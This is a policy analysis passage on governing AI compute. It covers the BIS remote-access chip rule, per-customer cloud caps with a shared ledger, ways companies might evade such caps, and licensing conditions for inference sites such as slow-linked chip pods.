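The central provision requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows that the site will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to certain customers. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The rule therefore still applies if a Chinese company rents through a subsidiary in Dublin. It also covers indirect access, including computing power that a Chinese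 user buys through a reseller.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 per H100 ≈ 758 H100s

The threshold is about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or four to five of the racks Nvidia sells them in. At 758 H100s, it is 47 times MIRI's limit of 16 but far below any threshold in Biden's reporting rules. It allows useful training runs but keeps the largest ones out of reach. A customer using that many H100s at half their peak 16-bit speed could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about three months, but would need more than eight years to reach 10^26 operations.

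According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold of 758 H100s also applies to the combined total across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. The rule can therefore cover a training run spread over several sites. An operator with a well-connected network could also exceed the threshold by renting 100 chips to Chinese customers at each of eight sites. Morrison Foerster suggests that such operators consider separating the capacity that serves these customers from the rest.

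Accounts of the rule leave some doubt about whose use counts toward the threshold. BIS's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes a threshold for what a data center provides to companies from the listed countries. If the threshold applies to each company separately, it caps each customer's use. If it applies to all of them together, one Chinese customer with 700 H100s could leave only 58 for the others, and a provider would have to divide the allowance among competitors.

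A license can also become necessary after the chips have arrived. Suppose a data center in Norway buys 5,000 H100s for European customers and two years later rents 1,000 to a Chinese company. The change of use needs a license even though the chips stay in Norway. BIS decides on applications case by case. Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must all check who their customers are and who owns or controls them. This duty is similar to the know-your-customer duty that the January 2024 proposal would have placed on American cloud companies.

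Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives the deadline as February 17, 2027. An operator that misses it will "face future export restrictions", so it may not be able to buy more chips. This threat should work well against a company that is expanding, but much less well against one that already has all the chips it needs.

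Of the rule's several exclusions, the most important for a licensing system covers commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS considers these harmless to national security. But the accelerators that rank videos can also train language models, so the exclusion depends on someone knowing what the accelerators are being used for. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect had an extra 30 days. The rule seems to leave out Chinese companies that rent accelerators inside the United States, because nobody exports a chip when an American data center buys one from an American supplier. Biden's proposed identity rules would have covered those customers.

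Another part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients based in the United States don't need a license as long as monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule also formally removed the diffusion rule from the regulations.

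BIS (2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is very unusual. BIS did not write the rule alone, and may not have written it at all. This could be a one-time result of the Megaspeed affair, but it shows how quickly the agency that knows an industry can lose control of the rules for it.

### The bill that would settle the law

The November rule attaches a condition to the export or transfer of the chips themselves and doesn't classify renting as an export. Wiley's lawyers think it narrows the old position on cloud services without entirely overturning it. A future administration could restore the old position by changing the rule again. Operators might also challenge BIS's view of deals they made before November, since Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's legal claims about those deals contestable.

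The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to remote access. Representative Michael Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced it in 2025, and the House has passed it. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, published in November, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) expected this bill or a similar one to move forward now that Nvidia's best-known defender was weakened, but they warned that badly designed restrictions would harm American interests. The Senate had not passed the bill by early December. If it doesn't before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to start again in both chambers.

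If the bill became law, the government could regulate the service as well as the hardware. It could order a provider to stop serving a customer even if the provider did not want more chips. The bill would still not be a domestic licensing law, because it concerns access by foreigners.

### How far the bargain would carry over

Control of the chip supply made operators accept these conditions. American operators would probably accept them too if a law let Nvidia deliver large orders only to licensed sites. They buy new accelerators constantly, and a company that fell two years behind would lose most of its customers.

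The analogy is limited, though, because a foreign buyer starts with few chips and gains from each approval, while a license would impose a new condition on chips the big American owners already have. Those owners could also fight it in American courts and in Congress, where G42 has little influence. A domestic licensing law could offer them relief from other rules or protection from unlicensed competitors in exchange, but neither would be as valuable to them as the chips were to Humain.

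The conditions also have to last as long as the data centers they apply to. Planning, powering and filling a large data center usually takes at least a year or two. A company that chose a site in Malaysia in January 2025 would have faced both a national cap and an approval process. By May it would have faced neither, and might have signed contracts with Chinese customers. In November 2026, with the data center perhaps half full, it would have needed a license both to receive more chips and to keep its largest Chinese customers.

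The first weeks of the November rule suggest what such changes cost. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. Nvidia also reportedly told its partners to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have put related loans on hold. Some of this business may return once licenses arrive. But a lender that has seen three sets of rules in two years will charge more to lend under a fourth, and a licensing body that wanted operators to invest in monitoring equipment would have to promise them stable terms. The United States has also withdrawn pre-approved status from chip factories abroad, so even existing approvals offer limited security.

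Frequent changes can keep caps from going out of date. The diffusion rule's ceiling for a nationally approved operator at the end of 2026 was 270,000 H100s, and by November 2026 the largest site in the world had more than five times that capacity. A cap written into a treaty in 2025 and left alone would have become either meaningless or crippling, depending on its purpose. It would probably be better for a treaty to set a procedure for changing the caps, with notice periods and protection for existing sites, than to set permanent caps.

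Enforcement was limited throughout. In 2025 BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, the region it later considered most at risk of diversion. Much of the work therefore fell to Nvidia and its distributors, whose income depends on sales. Megaspeed and its data centers were known, yet the government did not visit until 2025. A licensing system for a few dozen very large sites could manage with a modest staff, but only if the staff were stationed at the sites, as resident nuclear inspectors are.

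### Aimed at rivals

Export controls restrict foreigners, and American companies often gain from them. The diffusion rule required American operators to keep at least half of their capacity in the United States. The 2026 draft would have drawn foreign investment to American data centers. Under the November rule, Amazon could put a million chips in Malaysia and only have to file monthly reports with the government, as long as it didn't rent too many to Chinese companies. All of these measures would tend to concentrate AI chips in the United States, where the largest training runs already take place.

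The political support for export controls doesn't extend to a limit on chip concentration. Members of Congress who want to keep chips from China can vote for export controls without slowing any company in their own districts. A limit on domestic training would restrain the companies they are trying to help, and the administration that issued the November rule has rejected a slowdown outright. The legal authority for export controls doesn't cover a domestic limit either, because Nvidia's sale of chips to a data center in Indiana isn't an export.

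## How cloud providers could cap each customer's capacity

A customer cap limits how much accelerator capacity one customer can use, no matter who owns the chips. It is meant to stop customers from renting more capacity from a licensed data center than the concentration limit allows them to own. The November 2026 export rule sets a similar threshold at about 758 H100s, but only for customers from certain countries.

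### What providers already measure

Cloud companies have most of the information a cap requires. Heim and colleagues interviewed six of them between October 2023 and February 2024 and read the privacy policies of large and small providers. The most useful records are those used for billing, which show what kind of chips a customer rented, how many, and for how long. Even a customer that lies about its name can hardly falsify these records, because the provider measures the usage itself.

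Providers also collect operating data to keep their machines running, such as the power each server draws, the traffic between servers and, at some companies, how busy each chip is. Customers could disguise patterns in this data by running their software less efficiently. Providers generally design their services so that they can't inspect a customer's code or data.

A cap relies mostly on record keeping and enforcement, two of the four duties that Heim and colleagues would give providers. Verification matters when a customer asks for more than the cap, because the provider then has to check that the actual use matches the stated purpose. Security also matters, since an intruder who took over other customers' accounts could use up their allowances.

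Heim and colleagues estimate the FLOP behind a customer's bill by multiplying the peak speed of the rented chips by the rental time and by the share of peak speed the customer probably reached. The calculation works for any workload. It overstates the usage of customers who leave reserved chips idle, but a provider could correct this with the counters built into the chips. The rough figure is probably good enough for a cap, and counting idle chips gives customers a reason to return those they don't need.

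### Chips held at once and chip-hours

A cap could limit the number of chips a customer holds at once, or the chip-hours it uses over a period. Limiting chips is simpler, but it restricts only how fast the customer can compute, and a developer can save a half-trained model and continue training it later.

Suppose the cap is 32 H100s and a customer runs all of them for a year, on 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed:

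32 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 10^24 FLOP

The MIRI draft forbids training above 10^24 FLOP, which takes about 280,000 H100-hours, or 32 H100s running for a year. If each provider caps a customer at that level, a customer who rents 32 H100s from each of four providers for a year stays within every provider's cap but gets 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total.

A limit on the number of chips alone also has to be low to be safe, which is hard on customers with uneven needs. A university group might want 320 H100s for nine days before a conference and almost none for the rest of the year. If every customer could hold 320, one could keep them all year and reach 10^25 FLOP. Adding a budget of 70,000 H100-hours a year would let the university group do its work while limiting every customer to no more than eight H100s could provide running all year.

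| Cap | Most one customer could compute in a year |
|---|---|
| 32 H100s at once, counted separately by four providers | 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 32 H100s at once, counted across all providers | 10^24 FLOP |
| 320 H100s at once, counted across all providers | 10^25 FLOP |
| 320 H100s at once and 70,000 H100-hours a year, counted across all providers | 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP |

A budget of chip-hours isn't enough by itself either. With 280,000 H100-hours and no limit on the number of chips, a customer could rent 10,000 H100s and reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, probably before anyone reviewed the bill. The budget should also cover a rolling twelve months. If it reset every January 1, a customer with 320 H100s could use two years' allowance in under three weeks around New Year.

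Caps of this size can't enforce the MIRI draft's lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, above which a developer needs approval to train. That is about 2,800 H100-hours, or less than four days on 32 H100s. To keep every customer below it, a regulator would have to limit each one to about a third of a chip, which would make a lot of harmless work impossible. The regulator would need another way to find out who is training between the two thresholds.

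### One ledger for all providers

Heim and colleagues think a developer would find it hard to split a very large training run among providers. A new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much computation as the last. If the threshold is just above the computation used for the largest existing models, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one, and few providers have enough chips. This argument doesn't apply to a low cap, because even a small cloud company can rent out 32 H100s, and a developer could quickly find ten such companies. A low cap therefore depends on shared records far more than the thresholds in Biden's order did.

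Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, suggest that providers compare their lists of customers close to the threshold using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. Providers would also tell the government every six months how much capacity they had contracted to each region, so that officials could notice a sudden rise in use below the threshold. Heim and Egan think that sending information only from industry to government could ease the antitrust problem.

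A comparison of current customers would miss someone who used up an allowance at one provider and then moved to another. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers record how fast a customer uses computing power as well as the total it has used, because the rate shows when a customer is on course to exceed a threshold, even if it leaves before reaching it.

A central ledger would handle this better. Each provider would record its customers' chip-hours, converted to H100-equivalents, under an identifier for the customer's ultimate owner. Before renting out more chips, the provider would query the ledger and receive only a yes or a no. A customer could still get around the cap by renting from a foreign provider that doesn't report. One remedy, which Heim and colleagues mention, is to sell advanced chips only to countries that adopt the oversight rules.

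### From the first order to cutoff

A cap would work much like a credit limit. A new customer would get a small allowance after a basic identity check. Providers can already ration each account's capacity or cut it off, so they could impose the default cap mostly by changing settings. As a customer neared the cap, the provider would run the fuller know-your-customer checks on the customer's identity and owners and consult the ledger.

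To exceed the cap, a customer would need the regulator's approval, and the provider would refuse to supply more chips until it saw that approval. A useful approval would state the number of chips, the chip-hours, the purpose and an end date. Many applicants would want the chips for purposes other than training. For example, a hospital group that ran a diagnostic model on 40 H100s around the clock would exceed 280,000 H100-hours in a year.

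When a customer breaks the rules, the provider could reduce the number of chips it can use, stop a particular job, fine it, or close the account and report it. The right response depends on what the customer is running. A developer that has saved its model loses little except time if the provider interrupts training, but interrupting inference could immediately cut off doctors at a hospital that uses the model. Heim and colleagues find that providers can't currently cut off a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data, so closing an account stops everything it runs. It seems sensible to freeze a customer's growth first and close the account only if the violation continues. Heim and colleagues also want an appeals process and formal rules on when a developer may use a given amount of computing power.

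### Related companies and resold capacity

The obvious way to evade a cap is to rent as several customers. If ten subsidiaries each rented 32 H100s, the ledger would show their combined total only if it recorded their parent company. A rule that counted only stakes of at least 25% would identify no owner for a company with five equal partners, so the ledger would also need to record who controls each company in practice. It would still miss independent companies that had privately agreed to work together. A regulator would have to rely on penalties and on employees willing to report such agreements.

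Resale is easier to handle. A reseller should be treated as a provider, with the same duty to check its customers and enter them in the ledger, and this should apply to every reseller in a chain. Suppose a small cloud company rents 3,200 H100s from a licensed site and divides them among a hundred customers. Counting all 3,200 against the company's own cap would put it out of business, while ignoring them would let it supply anyone.

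Some companies sell access to finished models but not direct access to chips. Heim and colleagues leave such services out of their definition of a compute provider. This exclusion is reasonable when customers only send questions to a model. But if a service lets customers train the model further, the chip-hours used for that training should count toward the customers' caps, or resellers will start to describe themselves as model services.

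### Training spread over several sites

A ledger counts chips whether or not they are connected, so a customer can't get around the cap by splitting one run across four clouds if all four report the customer under the same name. Splitting a run becomes a problem when the participants are, or appear to be, different customers.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two practices that people often confuse. In distributed training, one company coordinates a run across distant data centers, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. In decentralized training, many contributors pool their chips without central control. Distributed training was already working for some of the largest models by 2025. It is less of a problem for caps than decentralized training, because a provider can fairly easily see what a customer does across the provider's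 own sites.

Decentralised training had reached a much smaller scale by July 2025. Startups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research had trained models with about 10 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) on chips in different continents, connected over the ordinary internet. Training such a model on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is about 6% of the level that the MIRI draft forbids. These models did worse on tests than others of similar size, though Kryś and colleagues note that the developers mainly wanted to show that the method worked.

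The method gives each site a full copy of the model and a different part of the data. The sites train separately and combine their results from time to time. Older techniques required sites to combine results constantly, over very fast links. Newer ones reduce communication by a factor of up to 500, and the sites that trained Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 synchronized once every 38 minutes.

Progress since then has mostly worried supporters of chip limits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) cites research showing that large-scale training can now be done with a hundredth as much bandwidth between chips. This undermines proposals to keep permitted clusters harmless by slowing their connections, which the agency in the MIRI draft could require. The paper also presents an objection from Mueller, a skeptic, that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so controlling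 it would mean controlling nearly all computers. It concludes that large training runs could become hard to detect physically within a decade if the trend continues. But it repeats the 2025 judgment that no one yet knows whether these training methods can keep up with the best models.

The main worry with a cap is that separate customers could each stay within it and pool their capacity. A hundred customers with 32 H100s each would have 3,200, enough to perform 10^24 FLOP in about four days, or about a week if poor connections wasted half of their capacity. Providers meter the data that enters and leaves their clusters, so they might detect the group from regular exchanges among its accounts. Kryś and colleagues point out that the participants could delay their exchanges to hide the pattern.

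*The Closing Window* (August 2026) considers several responses. Governments could limit the memory in unmonitored clusters, which would restrict the size of the models they can train, since each site has to hold a full copy of the model. The limit would have to be strict, because 32 H100s have about 2.5 terabytes of memory in total, enough to train a model of roughly 100 billion parameters. Governments could also lower the permitted cluster size, but this would bring many more harmless users under supervision. They could ask internet companies to look for suspicious traffic, though competent evaders might hide theirs, or they could leave the problem to intelligence agencies.

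Caps still have some use in 2026. Organizing a hundred customers, each with a plausible identity and none of them an informer, is much harder than opening four accounts. A cap should still stop a company that has money and a reputation to lose, but it would be unwise to rely on one against a government that can create as many fake companies as it likes.

### Developers that rent whole campuses

The leading developers are far above any general cap. OpenAI has a five-year, $300 billion contract with Oracle for computing (Scott 2026, *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts*). It has also arranged to take 457 megawatts of AMD chips for six years from TensorWave, a smaller provider (Dina 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*), and has leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

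If an H100 with its share of servers and cooling needs about 1.4 kilowatts, the TensorWave contract alone would power about 325,000 H100s, or about 10,000 times a cap of 32. The campus would power about 7 million. The figures would be higher in H100-equivalents, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

Anthropic spreads its business across more suppliers. It owes Google a minimum of $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft about $45 billion, even if it never uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Deals with SpaceX could add up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Anthropic's prospectus, cited in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). *Reports: Anthropic signs $45bn cloud computing deal with Nscale* (Kobie, 2026) describes a reported deal with Nscale for 460 megawatts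 at a single campus. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the company's total purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, most of which is for computing.

Anthropic has also built software that assigns its work to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at different clouds. Each cloud provider sees only the capacity it supplies, so Anthropic's total would be visible only in a ledger that counted all of these chips in one unit.

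A uniform cap can't work for customers as large as OpenAI. A cap of 32 H100s would shut down ChatGPT and Claude. A cap high enough for OpenAI's use at the end of 2025, about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, would let any customer who could pay for it perform 10^26 FLOP in about 16 hours. A cap between these two would ban a few developers and let everyone else grow up to the limit.

The alternative is a low cap for most customers and an individual ceiling for each large developer. There would be few ceilings to negotiate, because two developers account for most contracted spending on AI computing. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), based on an investor site's count of signed contracts, puts Microsoft a distant third at $70.9 billion. The count takes contracts at face value, including amounts buyers may never spend, but the gap is large enough that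 this hardly matters.

An individual ceiling could stop a developer from growing, or let it grow at a set rate, as the diffusion rule did for approved operators. It couldn't prevent training, because a company with enough chips to serve hundreds of millions of people also has enough to train a new model. The approval would have to specify what the chips may be used for, which would make it a license for the developer. This is probably unavoidable, because a cap can keep unlicensed developers small but can't control how a large licensed developer uses its chips.

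Individual ceilings could also be unfair. If the regulator based them on present use, OpenAI and Anthropic would keep their millions of chips, while a startup that wanted 5,000 would have to justify every one. Published criteria and a reserve of capacity for new developers would help, though any reserve adds to the total a regulator has to monitor.

Existing contracts would make a cap expensive for either the supplier or the customer. AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contract value as non-cancelable. Anthropic can leave its main deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier doesn't fix a serious breach, but it is unclear whether obeying a new legal cap would count as one. Sean notes that Anthropic pays only as suppliers deliver capacity. A law that stopped Google from delivering chips might leave the loss with Google, while a law that let Anthropic receive the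 chips but not train on them would leave it with Anthropic. Lawmakers could avoid the dispute by exempting existing contracts, but some of Anthropic's obligations run to 2045.

### Providers that are their own largest customers

Customer caps rely on the provider and the customer being different companies with somewhat different interests, but Meta and Google are often both. Heim and colleagues, whose proposal would also cover in-house use, acknowledge that such a company has a strong incentive to report falsely, and that close financial ties between a provider and a developer create a similar incentive. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, so each would be enforcing a cap on a company whose growth it profits from.

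They suggest whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and, in the longer term, rules that ensure enough independence between a provider and its customers. They draw on how regulators treat corporations that own banks. A licensee could begin by giving each internal division an account in the ledger, as if it were an outside customer. An auditor could then compare the sum of all accounts with the number of chips in the building. This would reveal chips the company had left out of the ledger, but not a false division of chips between, say, advertising and model research.

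Leases also blur the line between customer and operator. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, Forlini writes, partners will provide the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Anthropic will lease the computing. If one tenant takes a whole campus, the landlord has little reason to refuse that tenant, its only source of income. For such sites, the facility license should set the tenant's cap, and the tenant and landlord should both be responsible for keeping to it.

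### Privacy and power over rivals

Heim and Egan argue that controls based on cloud use need not sacrifice privacy, since providers already collect the information for billing. That is largely true of a single provider's records, but a ledger would combine records from different providers. A sudden rise in a developer's capacity could show when it was starting a large training run, which competitors would be eager to know. The regulator would also see this, and Heim and colleagues warn that governments would have strong incentives to misuse such access. A ledger that stored only running totals and returned only yes-or-no answers would expose less than one that kept a detailed history, but it would be less useful to investigators.

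Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers could put their own computing needs first and may "gain insight" into its plans. A cap would give these suppliers more power over Anthropic. Google, for example, would have to decide whether Anthropic's use looked suspicious and whether to slow it down, when Google might want the same chips for Gemini. A provider shouldn't have that discretion over a competitor. It could report each customer's usage and carry out orders, while the regulator decided on approvals and cutoffs. In an emergency, the provider could act first, and the regulator would review the decision within days.

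Some critics of the cloud industry would go further and regulate it more like a utility. Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, writes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold two-thirds of the cloud market, while the three largest American banks hold 35% of theirs. The federal legislation he proposes includes structural separation, which means keeping a cloud business apart from businesses that compete with its customers. It would also require neutral treatment of customers, make it easier for them to move their data and software between clouds, and include know-your-customer checks.

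Structural separation would remove much of the conflict of interest in enforcing caps, but it would mean breaking up some of the world's largest companies, and a licensing law that depended on it might never pass. Neutrality is easier to combine with a cap if the regulator sets the cap and every provider applies it the same way. Easier switching would make caps easier to evade, because a customer who can move a workload from Amazon to Microsoft in an hour can also move a half-trained model when its allowance at Amazon runs out. Lawmakers who want both competition and caps would need a working shared ledger first.

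## How much computing power serving AI users takes, and how a license could allow it

A developer could ask for a very high ceiling and say it needs the chips to serve the public. The regulator would then have to know how many chips that takes and what else those chips could do.

### The chips a billion users need

Suppose a billion people use 10,000 tokens a day each, counting both the text they send and the text they get back. Many models use only some of their parameters on any one token, so the calculation depends on the number of active parameters. Each one takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, and the whole service needs:

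10^9 people × 10^4 tokens × 2 × 10^11 FLOP = 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day

An H100 that sustains 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 30% of its 16-bit peak, performs 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the service would need about 77,000 of them.

Serving a smaller model on newer hardware takes far fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the output of a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with 32 billion active parameters. If each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the rack generates about 400,000 tokens per second. At that rate, 32 racks, or about 2,300 chips, could serve the billion people in the example.

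Real services use many more chips than the simple estimate. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI would have used about half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents for inference at the end of 2025. That comes to some 870,000 for roughly one billion users, or eleven times the simple estimate.

### Why real fleets are larger

Much of the difference comes from memory. To generate a token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, which for a single user takes much longer than the arithmetic. Operators therefore generate tokens for hundreds of users at once, so that one read serves them all. But the chips also have to store each user's context, meaning everything in the conversation so far, and read it again for every new token. For Kimi K2.6, 8,000 tokens of saved context take up about 280 megabytes.

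Longer inputs sharply reduce how many tokens chips can generate per second. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens per second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input. They could generate 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical for coding agents, and only 500 million with 128,000.

Agents and reasoning models also use more tokens. A model that generates 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a short answer uses two days of the example's allowance on one question. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 23.5 million per person per day. That is a fifth of what the example's billion people would use in the same time. Much of this was probably the same context sent again and again, which takes less computing power to process if the provider has saved it.

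Demand also varies over the day. If the busiest hour has twice the average traffic, serving the users in the example takes 154,000 H100s, half of which are idle on average. Anthropic has cut users' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times, which suggests that it has little spare capacity.

Figures for tokens served support the same conclusion. Google processes over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. That is 1.2 billion per second, ten times the traffic in the example. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about 5 billion per second for the whole world. Serving that many with the example's model would take 3.3 million H100s, roughly a fifth of the world total in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The true number of chips may be lower, since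 Google presumably uses small models for many search summaries. The Decoder also points out that token counts mostly measure computing effort and are a poor measure of how much people use a service.

Inference takes a large share of the leading developers' computing. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on computing for inference in 2025 and $4.1 billion on training, so inference took about 40% of the total. Final training runs are a small part of the rest, accounting for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, according to Epoch AI.

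### Half a day to the limit

The example's 77,000 H100s would take 12 hours to perform 10^24 FLOP, the most the MIRI agreement allows, if their operator switched them to training at the same speed. OpenAI's inference capacity would take about an hour, and even the 32 efficient racks could do it in two days at half their 8-bit peak. A license for inference on this scale would therefore also let the operator hold enough computing power to exceed the training limit within days.

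Making the fleet smaller doesn't solve the problem. In the example, serving 1.4 million people for a year takes 10^24 FLOP, so any service with more users than that has the hardware to break the limit within a year, if the operator can connect the chips well enough to train on them.

A higher limit eases the conflict. Under Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, the example's fleet would need 500 days to reach the limit, and OpenAI's inference capacity would need 44 days. An inspector who visited every month would have a fair chance of noticing a training run that long. Under the lower MIRI limit, the license has to make training difficult as well as illegal.

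### Sites and chips for inference only

The simplest license condition would forbid training at the site without restricting the hardware. The service would be no slower for users, but enforcement would depend entirely on whether inspectors can tell inference from training.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft already sell access to other developers' models through their own clouds, and a developer may be unable to switch those chips to research, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A license could require the chip operator and the model developer to be separate companies, so that both would have to cooperate in a forbidden run. This would help little at Google or Meta, where the operator is also the developer.

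Chips that are bad at training would be a stronger safeguard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of ways to check compliance with an AI treaty, lists Groq's chips, Amazon's Inferentia and Sohu as possible starting points. But current inference chips don't limit training enough. For example, a 2023 blog post describes how to train on Inferentia. Manufacturers would have to make future chips deliberately inefficient at training. According to the survey, this would probably take one to four years. Such chips could serve users as fast as today's, but operators would first have to replace the chips they already own.

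### Small pods with slow links

A regulator could instead leave the chips as they are and restrict the connections between them. When thousands of chips train one model, they exchange gradients, the corrections to the model's parameters that each group of chips computes from its share of the data. Chips that serve users send and receive only text, which is far less data than gradients.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a design that groups chips into pods of 128. Links inside a pod are fast, but each pod can exchange only 1 megabit (125,000 bytes) per second with everything outside it. The numbers are illustrative and come mostly from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained largely on pods of 128 H100s.

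| Traffic in or out of one pod | Bytes per second |
|---|---|
| Gradients in ordinary training | 131 billion |
| Gradients if training needed 10,000 times less communication | 13.1 million |
| Proposed limit | 125,000 |
| Text for inference | 85,000 |

A full set of gradients for this model is about 812 gigabytes, and in ordinary training each pod has to send one every 6.2 seconds. The second row allows for methods that exchange a hundredth as much data a hundredth as often. Even with these methods, the limit would make training about 100 times slower.

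A developer could also divide the model's layers among the pods, so that each pod passes on its intermediate results instead of gradients. By the survey's estimate, such a run would process at most 1,250 tokens per second, about 2,000 times fewer than Meta's did.

The limit on pod size would have little effect on text services at present. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), a study of data centers in orbit, assumes 8,000 racks for training a trillion-parameter model but finds that a handful would be enough to serve it. It also finds that memory, not the network, limits the speed of inference. Today's electrical links already keep the fastest-connected groups to a single rack of about 72 to 144 chips, according to *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026). That paper describes optical links that could join more than 1,152 chips for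 faster inference. A limit of 128 chips would rule out groups that large, so it would hold back inference more as the technology spread.

The slow outside link is a bigger problem. Loading Llama into a pod at 1 megabit per second would take about 75 days, so the design includes a switch that opens a fast connection, perhaps every 48 hours. Sending a one-megabyte picture would take up a pod's whole outgoing link for eight seconds, which makes image and video services impractical. The survey suggests that most pods could handle only text, while a few with faster links could operate under closer oversight.

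Agents would slow down too. According to *DualPath* (2026), each server in Nvidia's standard design has a storage link of up to 400 gigabits per second, used partly for saved contexts. Even at that speed, storage can delay agents. SemiAnalysis also finds that serving agents requires moving saved contexts efficiently between machines. At 1 megabit per second, moving Kimi's 280 megabytes would take 37 minutes. A provider would have to either keep contexts on disks inside the pod and send each user back to the same pod, or reprocess the whole conversation.

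Pods are also a poor fit for the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP. A single pod of 128 H100s, training on 8-bit numbers at half its peak speed, could reach that limit in about 91 days without exchanging any data with other pods. A pod of 16 would need two years, but it would serve large models less efficiently. The larger pod would be safe enough under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, which it would take 25 years to reach.

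New training methods may also make the limit less effective. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) presents a method that needs orders of magnitude less bandwidth than ordinary training. The method runs at about the same speed whether the chips are together or far apart, while ordinary training slows down by a factor of more than 10 to 20 when they are far apart.

This doesn't yet defeat the design, which already allows for a 10,000-fold saving. A regulator could also tighten the limit, because compression could reduce text from 17 bits per token to less than one.

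Evaders might find it easier to bypass the link. A hidden radio as fast as a 5G phone could reconnect a pod to a training run, so the survey suggests enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks signals. Evaders could also train pods separately and combine the results whenever the switch opened. Over 48 hours, each pod would take about 28,000 training steps alone, far more than the 500 that researchers have shown to work on a small model. A fast connection that carried data only into the pod would still let operators load models but would prevent the pods from combining results.

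### Approved models and separate training sites

An authority could also approve particular models and the code that runs them, and chips would run nothing else. One example in the survey is running Llama 70B on a specified Nvidia server. By the survey's estimate, a secure version would take two to five years. Blocking only the operations used in training would leave operators more freedom, but according to the survey it may be impossible because those operations so closely resemble the ones used in inference.

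An approved list would also keep out a dangerous model trained elsewhere, which slow links can't do, but software improvements would have to wait for approval. For example, most large providers probably use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all at once. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2, so a service could lose up to half its capacity if the list left out the small model. Customers who adapt models to their own work would need approval for each version, and the authority might have thousands to examine.

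Separate licenses for training sites would avoid some of these restrictions. The training that the MIRI agreement permits doesn't need a large site, since 1,000 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. A few small training sites could have resident inspectors and ordinary networks, while only the much larger inference sites would have slow links. Scher and colleagues would monitor former frontier training sites more closely than others, because those sites could most easily be used for prohibited training again.

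Requiring separate licenses for serving users and for research could leave chips idle. A developer can now use its spare chips for research at night, when fewer users are active. With separate licenses, it would have to sell cheap inference during those hours or leave the chips unused, and buy others for its experiments.

### Where inference becomes development

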